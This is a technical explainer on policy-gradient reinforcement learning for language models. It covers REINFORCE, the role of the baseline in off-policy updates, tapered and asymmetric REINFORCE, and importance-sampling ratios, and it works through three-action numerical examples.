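# Importance-sampling corrections and what off-policy policy gradients reinforce

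## What does a policy gradient reinforce when the agent chooses its own actions?

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, something outside it scores the result, and a training procedure adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The main difference from supervised learning is that nobody supplies a right answer for the system to copy. Policy-gradient methods are the branch of reinforcement learning that directly adjusts the probabilities of actions. After each trial, they make the actions just taken slightly more or less likely, depending on the score.

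A *state* is the situation in which the system must act, and an *action* is one of the options available in that state. The *policy*, written π, assigns a probability to every action in every state. In modern practice it is a neural network with adjustable parameters θ. The *reward* is a numerical score, and a *rollout* is one sampled sequence of actions. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and a rollout is one generated response. The reward often arrives only once, at the end. For example, a response to a maths problem might receive 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

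*Policy Gradients*, a set of 2026 lecture slides from Stanford CS 224R, introduces the method as a weighted form of imitation. Imitation learning raises the log-probability of every action in a demonstration. A policy gradient does the same with the system's own rollouts but weights each one by its reward, so a rollout with a negative reward becomes less likely. Imitation can use anyone's actions, and the basic policy gradient formula also has no term for who produced them. However, the guarantee that following the gradient increases expected reward assumes that the policy being trained chose the actions.

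### The REINFORCE update

Take a single decision, with one state and a handful of actions. The quantity to maximise is the expected reward J, the reward of each action weighted by the policy's probability of taking it. Differentiating with respect to the parameters gives

$$\nabla J=\sum_a r(a)\,\nabla\pi(a)=\sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a)\,\nabla\log\pi(a)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[r(a)\,\nabla\log\pi(a)\big].$$

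The middle step uses the identity ∇log π = ∇π / π to turn a sum over all actions, most of which have unknown rewards, into an average over actions that the policy samples. We can therefore estimate the gradient by sampling actions and observing their rewards. The reward function can be a black box because we never differentiate it.

The vector ∇log π(a) is the *log-probability gradient*, the direction in parameter space that most increases the policy's log-probability of action a. The update moves the parameters along it:

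$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\,(r-b)\,\nabla\log\pi(a),$$

where α is a small step size and b is a *baseline*, a reference value subtracted from the reward. What remains, r − b, is the *advantage*. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, named this family of updates REINFORCE and proved that the average update never points downhill: its inner product with the gradient of expected reward is zero or positive. If every parameter has the same step size, the average update equals the gradient times that step size.

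When each token of a response is an action, the log-probability of the response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the update adds up the tokens' log-probability gradients and multiplies the sum by one advantage. Williams noted that this spreads credit or blame evenly over all the steps of an episode, and reported that learning was especially slow as a result. When rewards arrive during the episode, the CS 224R slides drop from each action's total the rewards that came before it, since an action cannot affect the past. With a single reward at the end, there are no earlier rewards to drop, so if a response makes a mistake but recovers and earns a positive advantage, the update reinforces the mistake with the same weight as the step that corrected it.

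The baseline seems to change what the update reinforces. On average it does not, provided that its value does not depend on the sampled action. Its contribution to the expected update is −b times the average log-probability gradient, and that average is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[\nabla\log\pi(a)\big]=\sum_a\nabla\pi(a)=\nabla\sum_a\pi(a)=\nabla 1=0.$$

Action probabilities sum to one whatever the parameters are, so raising some means lowering others. The terms in the expected gradient of log π therefore cancel when the actions are sampled from the same π, but they may not cancel when the actions come from another distribution.

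The baseline does change the noise in the update. The CS 224R slides give the example of a simulated humanoid that earns reward for forward velocity. In a batch of four rollouts where it falls forwards, stumbles forwards, walks and runs, all four rewards are positive, so without a baseline the update encourages all four, including the fall. Subtracting the average reward can give the two poor rollouts a negative advantage. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the version now common for language models, which samples K responses to the same prompt and uses their mean reward as the baseline. That mean includes the response's own reward, which breaks the independence condition, but on-policy this only multiplies the expected update by (K − 1)/K, without changing its direction.

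### Three actions

Suppose an agent chooses among three actions, A, B and C, with rewards 0.5, 1 and 0. Its policy is a *softmax*. Each action has an adjustable number, called its *logit*, and the action's probability is the exponential of its logit divided by the sum of the exponentials of all three logits. The current probabilities are (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), so the expected reward is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.8.

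For a softmax the log-probability gradient has a simple form, which Yao and colleagues also use in a three-action example of their own. With respect to the logits it is a vector with a 1 in the sampled action's place and 0 elsewhere, minus the vector of current probabilities. If the policy samples A, the gradient is (1, 0, 0) − (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) = (0.8, −0.7, −0.1). Multiplying by the advantage and averaging over the policy's own samples leaves one short expression for the expected change to each logit:

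$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta z_a]=\pi(a)\,\big(r(a)-J\big),$$

with the step size set to 1. For A this is 0.2 × (0.5 − 0.8) = −0.06, for B it is 0.7 × (1 − 0.8) = +0.14, and for C it is 0.1 × (0 − 0.8) = −0.08.

The table shows how individual samples add up to that result, once without a baseline and once with the expected reward of 0.8 as the baseline.

| Sampled action | Probability | Change to logits (A, B, C), baseline 0 | Change to logits (A, B, C), baseline 0.8 |
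|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | (+0.40, −0.35, −0.05) | (−0.24, +0.21, +0.03) |
| B | 0.7 | (−0.20, +0.30, −0.10) | (−0.04, +0.06, −0.02) |
| C | 0.1 | (0, 0, 0) | (+0.16, +0.56, −0.72) |
| Weighted average | | (−0.06, +0.14, −0.08) | (−0.06, +0.14, −0.08) |

The two columns differ for nearly every individual sample, but their averages are the same. Without a baseline, drawing A raises A's logit and drawing C changes nothing. With one, drawing A lowers A's logit and drawing C causes the largest change of any draw. A's logit still falls on average without a baseline, because B is drawn more often and each draw of B lowers it. The baseline cuts the variance of the update, summed over the three logits, from about 0.125 to 0.081. But the update to C's own logit becomes noisier, because most of it now comes from rare draws of C instead of small changes from the common draws of A and B.

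A's expected logit change is negative even though its reward is positive, because that reward, 0.5, is below the policy's average. If we swap the probabilities of B and C, so that the policy is (0.2, 0.1, 0.7), the average reward drops to 0.2 and the expected change to A's logit becomes +0.06, although A's reward and probability stay the same. An on-policy update reinforces actions that do better than the current policy's average, so the credit an action receives depends on the whole policy as well as on the action.

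### Why on-policy learning slows itself down

The factor π(a) makes the expected change to an action's logit smaller as the action becomes rarer. Suppose training has pushed C down to a probability of 0.01, with A at 0.22 and B at 0.77. The expected reward is now 0.88, and the expected change to C's logit is about −0.009, roughly a ninth of what it was. A single draw of C would now lower its logit by 0.87, up from 0.72, but such draws are ten times rarer. Because the slowdown comes from how rarely C is sampled, it lasts only as long as the policy being trained also chooses the actions.

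The expected update to an action's logit shrinks as the action becomes rare. This is convenient for bad actions, which need little further correction by then, but it is a weakness for good ones. If the policy has settled on A, with probabilities (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), the expected change to B's logit is only +0.005, although B's reward is twice A's.

Williams discussed several such cases. One is the linear reward-inaction automaton, an old two-action learning rule that is an instance of REINFORCE. Its expected movement is always towards the better action, but it has a nonzero probability of ending up permanently on the worse one. He compared it to a random walk between two absorbing barriers, where drift towards the good end makes that end more likely but doesn't rule out the other. Another case is a unit that searches for the maximum of a function by sampling from a normal distribution with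 adjustable mean and width. If rewards are never negative and there is no baseline, the width can shrink to zero before the mean reaches even a local maximum, which leaves the unit no variation to learn from.

These cases also qualify the baseline's neutrality. A baseline doesn't change the average update, which points toward higher expected reward either way. But a training run is a single path through many updates, and a baseline can change where that path ends. Williams considered a unit with two possible outputs and rewards that are always positive. Without a baseline, each update makes the sampled output more likely, so the unit can settle on the worse output if it happens to sample it often enough. With any baseline between the two rewards, every update makes the better output more likely.

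### When the actions come from another policy

An update is *on-policy* if the current policy sampled the actions in its data. It is *off-policy* if they came from a different *behaviour policy*, written μ. The derivation above covers only the on-policy case. A single gradient step changes the policy, so the plain method has to collect new data after every step (CS 224R slides). Generating that data is often the most resource-intensive part of training, and few large systems follow this rule strictly.

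The oldest departure from on-policy training is *replay*, in which the system stores past experience and trains on it again. Taking several gradient steps on one batch of rollouts has a similar effect, because after the first step the network differs slightly from the one that generated the batch. Delays also make data off-policy. Generation and training often run on separate machines at different speeds, so a long response may come from weights that the trainer has since updated many times. Yao and colleagues also list slow or irregular feedback, and environments that are too costly or unstable to query for new data.

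Two policies can differ even when their weights are identical. *Off-Policy RL* (2025), a technical essay, notes that language-model developers tend to generate text with one software package and train with another, sometimes at a different numerical precision, so the two programs compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. Changing the prompt can create a much larger difference. If a model generates responses with a hint in the prompt and then trains on them with the hint removed, the responses are sampled from π given the hint, but the update applies to π without it. Finally, the actions may come from another model, or from a human expert's demonstrations mixed into the training data.

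In these situations, the mismatch between the behaviour policy μ and the current policy π ranges from rounding error to text that π would almost never write. In all of them, the average is over samples from μ, while the logarithm is still of π's probability. The usual correction weights each sample by an importance ratio, which is π's probability of the sample divided by μ's.

### Credit to actions and credit to computations

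An update can strengthen both actions and the computations inside the network that produce them. It gives credit to an action when it raises that action's probability. The three-action example covers only this kind of credit, because its parameters are the logits themselves. In a real network, the logits are the output of a long internal calculation, and the update changes the weights that carry it out, strengthening some computations and not others. We can know exactly which actions became more probable without knowing which computations the update strengthened.

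Williams had the machinery for both. His simplest learning unit outputs 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and REINFORCE changes the weight on each of its inputs by

$$\Delta w_j=\alpha\,(r-b)\,(y-p)\,x_j,$$

where y is the output that the unit produced and x_j is the activity on input j. The advantage and the term y − p settle the direction and strength of the push on the output. The last factor settles which weights take part: an input that was silent on this trial leaves its weight untouched, however large the reward. For networks whose only randomness is in the final choice, Williams showed that ordinary backpropagation carries the log-probability gradient back through the hidden layers. A language model fits that description if its only randomness is the draw of the next token.

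Two networks can assign the same probabilities (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) to actions A, B and C for different reasons. One computes that B is best, while the other has memorised that B usually follows this prompt. If both sample B and receive the same reward, the gradient at the logits is identical, but it passes through the reasoning in the first network and the memorised association in the second. On-policy, the gradient passes through the same computations that set the probability with which the action was drawn. Off-policy, these computations may differ, because the behaviour policy μ produced the action but the gradient passes through the current network's computation of that action's probability.

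## What does the update reinforce if another policy chose the actions and nothing is corrected?

The simplest way to handle off-policy data is to ignore the mismatch. We take the actions that the behaviour policy μ chose, together with their rewards, and apply the REINFORCE update to the current policy π as if π had chosen them. The expected update is then the average of (r − b)∇log π(a) over μ's actions instead of π's. This is no longer the gradient of expected reward. It is the gradient of

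$$\tilde J(\pi)=\sum_a \mu(a)\,\big(r(a)-b\big)\,\log\pi(a).$$

The uncorrected update weights each action's log-probability by μ(a)(r(a) − b), which stays fixed as π learns. If no weight is negative, this is supervised learning on μ's data, with each example weighted by its advantage. Negative weights also push π away from actions that scored below the baseline. The update therefore trains π to imitate μ's successes and avoid μ's failures, which overlaps with maximising reward but is a different goal.

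### The best action can lose probability

Take the three actions from before, with rewards of 0.5 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, and the same current policy, (0.2, 0.7, 0.1). This time the samples come from a behaviour policy with probabilities (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), whose mean reward, written V^μ, is 0.5. The expected change to each logit is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}[\Delta z_a]=\mu(a)\,\big(r(a)-b\big)-\pi(a)\,\big(V^{\mu}-b\big).$$

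The first term is the direct effect of drawing the action. The second arises because probabilities must sum to one. It lowers every logit in proportion to π when the draw has a positive advantage, and raises every logit in the same proportion when the advantage is negative.

With no baseline, the average change in the logits is (+0.30, −0.25, −0.05). B has the highest reward, and every draw of B raises its logit. But B's logit falls on average because the behaviour policy draws B only one time in ten. It draws A eight times in ten, and each of those draws raises A's logit and lowers B's. On-policy, the same rewards and the same π gave (−0.06, +0.14, −0.08), so the mismatch reverses the sign for both A and B.

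If training continues on data from the same μ, π settles where the two terms balance, at π(a) = μ(a)r(a)/V^μ, or (0.8, 0.2, 0). This is the behaviour policy reweighted by reward. Its expected reward is 0.6, more than the behaviour policy's 0.5 but less than the 0.8 that π earned before training. Even a policy that already chose B almost every time would move away from B, with an expected change close to (+0.4, −0.4, 0).

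Subtracting a baseline of 0.5, the behaviour policy's mean reward, removes the second term and makes the change (0, +0.05, −0.05), so B rises. On-policy, a baseline does not change the average update, because the average log-probability gradient is zero. When μ supplies the samples, that average is μ(a) − π(a) for each logit, and the baseline adds −b times this average to the update. A positive baseline therefore lowers the logits of actions that μ takes more often than π, and raises those of actions that π takes more often. In the example, it subtracts 0.30 from A's change and adds 0.30 to B's.

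Adding a constant to every reward has the same effect as lowering the baseline by that constant, so it also changes what an uncorrected update reinforces. With no baseline, if correct answers score 1 and wrong answers score 0, the update is plain supervised learning on the correct answers. If wrong answers score −1 instead, the update also pushes π away from them.

### The four parts of the loss

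*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) rewrites this objective so that each of these forces has its own term. The result uses the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how far one distribution is from another. KL(μ‖π) is the average of log(μ/π) over samples from μ. It is zero when the two distributions match and grows without limit as π's probability approaches zero on something that μ produces.

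They write R for the reward of a response and c for the baseline, which they subtract from R. Their Proposition 3.1 states that the uncorrected update minimises, on average, the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mu,c}(\pi)=C+R^+_\mu\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu^+_R\,\|\,\pi)-R^-_\mu\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu^-_R\,\|\,\pi)-c\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi).$$

The proof splits the average of (R − c) log(π/μ) into three sums, one over responses with positive reward, one over responses with negative reward, and one for the baseline. Each sum equals a KL divergence up to a constant.

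C does not depend on π, so it does not affect training. The next term pulls π towards μ_R^+, the distribution that gives each response with a positive reward a probability proportional to μ's probability times the reward. R_μ^+ is the sum of those products. In the three-action example, μ_R^+ is (0.8, 0.2, 0), which is the policy that training without a baseline settled on.

The third term does the reverse for μ's responses with negative rewards. Because of its minus sign, the loss falls as π moves away from them. The three-action example has no negative rewards, so this term is zero there, but it would become nonzero if we subtracted 0.5 from every reward.

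The last term comes from the baseline. If c is negative, the term pulls π towards everything μ does, whether it succeeds or fails, and if c is positive, it pushes π away from all of it. When π equals μ, the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero, which also explains why the baseline is neutral on-policy.

The weights on the three divergences add up to R_μ^+ − R_μ^- − c. This is the behaviour policy's mean reward minus the baseline, the factor V^μ − b in the logit formula. Attraction outweighs repulsion overall when this sum is positive. When it is negative, repulsion is stronger, and the update moves probability from μ's samples to the actions that are already likely under π.

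### Why the penalty on failures has no floor

A loss that pulls π towards a target is lowest when π matches the target. Pushing π away from a target can lower the loss without limit, because KL(μ_R^-‖π) grows arbitrarily large as the probability of even a single failure approaches zero.

In on-policy training, a policy that rarely produces a failure rarely trains on it, so the average update against the failure shrinks as the failure becomes rare. In off-policy training, the failure keeps appearing in the data as often as the behaviour policy produces it. In the three-action example with a baseline of 0.5, C's logit falls by an average of 0.05 at every step, whether π's probability of C is 0.1 or one in a million.

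This does no harm in a table of three logits, because C's probability just approaches zero. But a language model uses the same weights to produce every response, so a push that never weakens distorts the weights for all responses. Le Roux and colleagues describe this push as a destructive force that drives logits towards minus infinity and eventually makes the output degenerate.

Subtracting the mean reward of a group of responses makes their advantages sum to zero, but *ASymPO* (2026) points out that successes and failures may still contribute unequally to the loss. Each response enters the loss as its advantage times its negative log-probability under π, so the failures contribute more if they have become much less likely than the successes.

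Trainers can limit the damage by stopping early, adding a penalty for departing from μ, or lowering the baseline. Le Roux and colleagues object that all of these work by partly ignoring the failures. In general, a baseline guarantees stability only if it is no higher than the worst reward. No response then has a negative advantage, so the model learns nothing from what went wrong.

### Treating successes and failures differently

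Their remedy, *tapered off-policy REINFORCE* (TOPR), keeps the failures but restores the brake. It uses the importance ratio π/μ, which the next section treats in full, and applies it only to the failures:

$$\nabla J_{\mathrm{TOPR}}=\sum_{R\ge 0}\mu\,R\,\nabla\log\pi+\sum_{R<0}\mu\,\min\!\Big(\frac{\pi}{\mu},1\Big)R\,\nabla\log\pi.$$

Successes count as ordinary supervised examples, with a weight that doesn't depend on π. A failure has its full weight while π is at least as likely as μ to produce it, and its weight shrinks as π's probability of producing it falls below μ's. In the example with 0.5 subtracted from every reward, C counts as a failure. Once π's probability of C has fallen to 0.01, the ratio of π's probability to μ's is 0.1, so draws of C push a tenth as hard as they would without the correction. Le Roux and colleagues proved that the resulting objective has an upper bound,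 and that it would have none if failures had any fixed positive minimum weight.

Leaving the ratio off the successes is deliberate. If π gives a good response a very low probability, the ratio is also very low, so a ratio-weighted update would barely raise that probability. This is the on-policy weakness from the previous section, where a policy that had settled on A hardly learned about B. Supervised weighting avoids this weakness, but it optimizes a different objective from expected reward.

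Le Roux and colleagues tested the method in early 2025 on Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta. The model generated 16 solutions to each of 7,473 training problems from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths, and 32 solutions to each of 7,500 from MATH, a harder benchmark of high-school competition problems. Correct answers scored +1 and wrong answers −1, with no baseline and no KL penalty. The model then trained on the whole dataset once without generating new solutions, so the data became more off-policy with every step.

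On GSM8K, uncorrected REINFORCE improved at first and then collapsed. By the end, most of its solutions were invalid because they lacked the phrase that introduces the final answer. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that stops a sample's gradient once its ratio has moved too far, made little progress because most samples soon passed that limit and stopped contributing. TOPR kept improving and reduced the share of invalid solutions. Training on the successes alone was also stable but ended substantially less accurate. On MATH, TOPR nearly doubled the base model's accuracy on a single attempt.

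The default GSM8K setup was easy for corrected methods because only about a third of the solutions were failures and the training software limited the size of each gradient. The full, uncapped ratio did as well as TOPR in this setup, although its gradients grew steadily. Le Roux and colleagues then raised the share of failures to 60 per cent and loosened the gradient limit a hundredfold. With the uncapped ratio, the share of the model's solutions that were bad rose from 12 per cent before training to 31 per cent by the end, whereas TOPR still improved on its starting point.

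They also measured how much weight failures should have. With rewards of ±1, a success has weight 1 − c and a failure 1 + c, so the baseline changes the effective share of successes from the actual share p to

$$\tilde p=\frac{p\,(1-c)}{1+(1-2p)\,c}.$$

Accuracy peaked when the effective share of successes was about 10 to 20 per cent, whether they made up 10 or 50 per cent of the actual data. One proposed explanation is that hard problems produce most of the failures, so weighting failures more heavily gives those problems more influence.

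If we set c to the mean reward, 2p − 1, the formula always gives an effective share of one half, so an effective share of 10 to 20 per cent requires a baseline above the mean. When half the data are successes, the mean reward is zero and a share of 15 per cent requires c = 0.7. Research on the fully uncorrected update instead recommends a baseline below the mean.

### Moving the baseline past the behaviour policy's mean

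In *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025) kept the uncorrected update and varied only the baseline V that is subtracted from the reward. They start from the idea that a model has less to learn from another model's failures than from its own, because it may not have been likely to make those mistakes.

For a softmax over a finite set of actions, they worked out where training on data from a fixed μ ends. If V is below μ's mean reward, it converges to

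$$\pi^*(a)=\frac{\max\!\big(0,\;\mu(a)(r(a)-V)-\tau\big)}{V^\mu-V},$$

where τ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Actions whose weight μ(a)(r(a) − V) is no greater than τ disappear, and raising the baseline can only shrink the set that survives. When V reaches μ's mean, only the action with the largest weight survives, apart from exact ties. Above the mean, the outcome depends on where π started.

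The table applies this to the three-action example.

| Baseline | Expected logit change (A, B, C) | Policy at which training settles | Its expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | (+0.90, −0.85, −0.05) | (0.80, 0.13, 0.07) | 0.53 |
| 0 | (+0.30, −0.25, −0.05) | (0.80, 0.20, 0) | 0.60 |
| 0.4 | (+0.06, −0.01, −0.05) | (0.60, 0.40, 0) | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | (0, +0.05, −0.05) | (0, 1, 0) | 1 |
| 0.8 | (−0.18, +0.23, −0.05) | (0, 1, 0) | 1 |

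A higher baseline has no apparent downside in this example, but that depends on the rewards. Suppose A's reward is 0.9 instead of 0.5, which raises the behaviour policy's mean to 0.82. With the baseline at that mean, A's weight is 0.8 × 0.08 = 0.064 and B's is 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.018. Training settles on A and eliminates B, the better action, because μ took B too rarely for its higher reward to compensate.

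A baseline above the mean reward can give much worse results. With A's reward back at 0.5, the baseline still at 0.8, and π starting at (0.2, 0.1, 0.7), the expected change in the logits is (−0.18, +0.05, +0.13). C gains the most, although it has the lowest reward and every draw of C lowers its logit. Most samples are draws of A with an advantage of −0.3, and each one lowers A's logit and raises the others in proportion to their probability under π, so C's rises most. Training ends with π always choosing C and receiving no reward.

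In practice, training periodically replaces the behaviour policy with a copy of the current one. Arnal and colleagues analysed this as a series of rounds, each run to convergence. If the baseline is below μ's mean reward, no round lowers the expected reward relative to the policy that supplied its data. But the series reaches the best action only if the baseline is below a second, lower threshold.

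In the variant where A earns 0.9, that threshold is about 0.67. With a baseline between 0.67 and 0.82, the first round still improves on μ, but it reduces B's probability to zero, and no later round can raise it again. Below the threshold, B keeps some probability and eventually becomes more likely than A, though this happens slowly if the baseline is low. After the first round, B's probability relative to A's grows by a factor of 1.33 per round with a baseline of 0.6, but by only 1.11 with a baseline of 0.

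The same pattern appeared in a simulation with 100 actions, random rewards between 0 and 1 and a behaviour policy whose mean reward was about 0.54. The final policy kept many actions when the baseline was below that mean, but only one when the baseline was at or above it. In the latter case, 40 rounds of refreshing the behaviour policy did not restore the lost actions. Baselines just under the mean, such as 0.525, also led to worse policies than baselines of 0.5 or less.

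### Asymmetric REINFORCE on language models

For a language model, μ's mean reward varies from prompt to prompt, so Arnal and colleagues set the baseline to the mean reward of eight responses to the same prompt, plus an offset δV. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B on MATH with rewards of ±1, and refreshed the behaviour policy every 250 training steps.

Accuracy on the training problems improved as the offset approached zero from below, and test accuracy also improved, but less. At offsets of zero and above, both collapsed, and they collapsed sooner at larger offsets. On the Llama model, all seven runs with an offset of zero collapsed, while seven runs with an offset of −0.1 were more stable. Arnal and colleagues suggest an offset of about −0.1 but say that larger experiments are needed.

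The signs in this literature are easy to confuse. Arnal and colleagues add a negative number to the mean, whereas Yao and colleagues describe the same method as subtracting a positive one. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) defines the baseline as the mean plus δ and attributes a recommendation of δ = 0.01 to Arnal and colleagues. That value would raise the baseline slightly, into the range where their runs collapsed.

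A lowered baseline has had mixed results elsewhere. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) compares asymmetric REINFORCE with GRPO, a common method that combines a group-mean baseline with PPO's ratio limits. In one off-policy setting, asymmetric REINFORCE averaged 48.4 across seven maths benchmarks, and GRPO averaged 46.4. Asymmetric REINFORCE scored higher on four of the benchmarks, including MATH-500 (79.2 against 70.2), and lower on the three sets of AMC and AIME competition problems.

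Arnal and colleagues attribute the collapse to lost diversity. A policy that settles on one action can still do well on a single problem, but a language model has to stay flexible across many prompts. They found that the model's entropy, a measure of how varied its outputs are, fell faster with higher baselines. Le Roux and colleagues attribute the collapse to updates that never stop pushing down the logits of failures. The two explanations are compatible, because this pushing continues even when the baseline is below the mean. In the three-action example with a baseline of 0.4, the probabilities settle at (0.6, 0.4, 0), but C's logit keeps falling by 0.04 per step. Unlike a small table of logits, a shared network may not be able to handle this indefinitely.

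The GSM8K collapse also shows why the baseline has to depend on the prompt. About two-thirds of those solutions were correct, so the overall mean reward was roughly +0.33, and a baseline of zero was safely below it. But for any problem the model solved less than half the time, the mean reward was negative, so a baseline of zero was too high.

The truncated ratio probably explains the conflicting advice on where to set the baseline. TOPR reduces the weight of a failure as it becomes less likely under π, so a raised baseline can emphasise failures without pushing their probability down indefinitely. The uncorrected update has no such limit, and a lower baseline is its main protection. This is an inference from two separate studies, because no experiment here varies the baseline and the ratio together on the same data.

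### A lowered baseline as pessimism

The baseline also affects responses that μ never produces. For such a response, the first term of the logit formula is zero, so the expected logit change is −π(a)(V^μ − b). The logit falls if the baseline is below μ's mean reward and rises if it is above, even though the data contains no reward for that response.

*Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) develops the first half of this into a theory and connects it to *pessimism*, a principle from offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns from a fixed dataset. Pessimism means assuming the worst about options that the data covers poorly, because nothing would correct an overestimate there.

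They write the baseline as the group mean minus a positive number δ. Subtracting δ adds δ times an ordinary imitation gradient to the update, which raises the log-probability of everything μ produced. They show that, under suitable conditions, training with this term amounts to a game in which an opponent picks the least favourable reward function that still fits the data, and the policy does as well as it can against that choice.

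Lowering the baseline below the mean reduces how much the data has to cover. The guarantee for a baseline at the mean requires data that covers every policy the training could consider. If the baseline is lowered, the result is guaranteed to be nearly as good as any comparison policy that the data covers well, even if coverage elsewhere is poor.

The theory requires a KL penalty that keeps π close to a reference policy, so it doesn't apply directly to the update that Arnal and colleagues ran. Cao and colleagues prove that without this penalty, an uncorrected update generally moves π off the optimal policy even if π starts there, as happened to B in the three-action example. The only alternative to the penalty within the family of updates they study is to weight each whole response by its importance ratio.

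Their analysis also covers only a lowered baseline. By the same algebra, raising the baseline would subtract the imitation gradient and push π away from the data. In their guarantee, δ shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of prompts, whereas the offset that worked for Arnal and colleagues was fixed at −0.1.

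## What does the likelihood ratio repair, and what does it cost?

An uncorrected update counts each action as often as the behaviour policy μ takes it. The standard repair keeps the same samples but changes how much each one counts. The on-policy gradient is an average over actions that π samples, and multiplying and dividing every term by μ(a) turns it into an average over actions that μ samples:

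$$\nabla J=\sum_a \mu(a)\,\frac{\pi(a)}{\mu(a)}\,\big(r(a)-b\big)\,\nabla\log\pi(a)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\big[w(a)\,\big(r(a)-b\big)\,\nabla\log\pi(a)\big].$$

The factor w(a) = π(a)/μ(a) is called the *importance ratio*, and using samples from one distribution to estimate an average under another is called *importance sampling*. Computing the ratio requires the sampled action's probability under both policies, so the system that generates the data has to record μ(a) as it acts.

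In the three-action example, π is (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) and μ is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), so the ratios π/μ are (0.25, 7, 1). In the table, each sample's update is multiplied by its ratio.

| Sampled action | Probability under μ | Ratio | Weighted change to logits (A, B, C), baseline 0 | Weighted change to logits (A, B, C), baseline 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.25 | (+0.10, −0.09, −0.01) | (−0.06, +0.05, +0.01) |
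| B | 0.1 | 7 | (−1.40, +2.10, −0.70) | (−0.28, +0.42, −0.14) |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | (0, 0, 0) | (+0.16, +0.56, −0.72) |
| Average under μ | | 1 | (−0.06, +0.14, −0.08) | (−0.06, +0.14, −0.08) |

Both averages equal the on-policy update because, in expectation, each action now counts as often as π would have taken it. μ draws B with probability 0.1, but each draw has weight 7, so B's expected weight is 0.7, its probability under π. Draws of A are common, and each has weight 1/4.

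The ratio also restores the other on-policy properties, good and bad. The baseline again has no effect on the expected gradient, the penalty on a failure shrinks as π becomes less likely to produce it, and good actions that π almost never takes are reinforced very little.

### Actions that the behaviour policy never takes

The derivation divides by μ(a), so μ must give positive probability to every action that π might take. The reverse isn't required, because an action that only μ takes has a ratio of zero and adds nothing to the estimate.

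Text generation can break this condition even when both policies share the same weights, because many generators discard unlikely tokens to which the trainer's π still gives some probability. Top-p sampling, for instance, keeps only the most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen total, then rescales those probabilities to sum to one.

Suppose the generator samples from π but discards every C. The behaviour policy is then about (0.22, 0.78, 0), and A and B both have a ratio of 0.9. With no baseline, the average update is still (−0.06, +0.14, −0.08), but only because C's reward is zero. If C's reward were 2, the correct change to its logit would be +0.10, but the estimate would remain −0.08 because C is never sampled.

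In general, the weighted update treats every action that μ cannot take as if its reward equalled the baseline. With C's reward back at zero and a baseline of 0.8, the average update becomes (−0.08, +0.08, −0.01), so the baseline now affects the average update. More data from the same generator does not help. The only visible symptom is that the ratios average 0.9 instead of 1, because π puts only 0.9 of its probability on actions the generator can take.

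### A few samples carry most of the weight

If μ can take an action but rarely does, the correction is right on average and noisy in any one batch. The usual measure of this noise is the mean squared ratio, which is 1 when the two policies match. In the example it is

$$0.8\times 0.25^2+0.1\times 7^2+0.1\times 1^2=5.05,$$

and B accounts for 4.9 of it.

For a rollout of several actions, the ratio is π's probability of the whole sequence divided by μ's. The environment's probabilities are the same in both and cancel, leaving the product of the per-step ratios. If an agent faces the three-action choice ten times independently, the mean ratio is still 1, but the mean squared ratio is 5.05 to the tenth power, or about 11 million.

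A typical rollout from μ contains eight As, one B and one C, and its ratio is about 0.0001. A typical rollout from π, with two As, seven Bs and one C, has a ratio of about 51,000, but μ produces that mix only once in about 430,000 attempts. There is about an 86 per cent chance that no rollout in a batch of 1,000 from μ contains six or more Bs, and the ratios in such batches average 0.15. The learner therefore makes many updates that are far too small and, occasionally, an enormous one.

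The *effective sample size* expresses this loss as a number of equally weighted samples:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

If ten draws match μ's proportions exactly, their ratios sum to 10 and their squared ratios sum to 50.5, so they are worth about two equally weighted samples. In large batches, the effective sample size approaches the actual size divided by the mean squared ratio. The ten-step problem therefore needs about 11 million rollouts for each effective one.

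If all ten draws are A, which happens about 11 per cent of the time, the ratios are equal and the measure takes its maximum value of 10, even though the batch contains no information about B. The measure also ignores rewards and gradients, so it does not reflect how a baseline affects variance. Without a baseline, the variance of the single-step update, summed over the three logits, rises from 0.125 on-policy to 0.67 off-policy. With a baseline of 0.8, it rises only from 0.081 to 0.089, because the heavily weighted draws of B then have a small advantage.

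A good baseline is not enough for long sequences, however, because the variance of whole-rollout ratios typically grows exponentially with length. Cao and colleagues refer to this problem by its usual name in the field, the *curse of horizon*. Even if the mean squared ratio were only 1.01 per token and the ratios were independent, the mean squared ratio for a 1,000-token rollout would be about 21,000.

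### Weighting each reward separately

Part of this variance is avoidable. A reward at step t cannot depend on later actions, so it needs only the ratios up to t. This is *per-decision* importance sampling, which Precup, Sutton and Singh introduced in 2000 to estimate the value of one policy from another's data. Applied to the policy gradient, it gives

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\Big[\sum_t r_t\,(w_1w_2\cdots w_t)\sum_{k\le t}\nabla\log\pi(a_k\mid s_k)\Big].$$

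Dropping the later ratios leaves the average unchanged because, whatever has happened up to step t, each later ratio averages 1.

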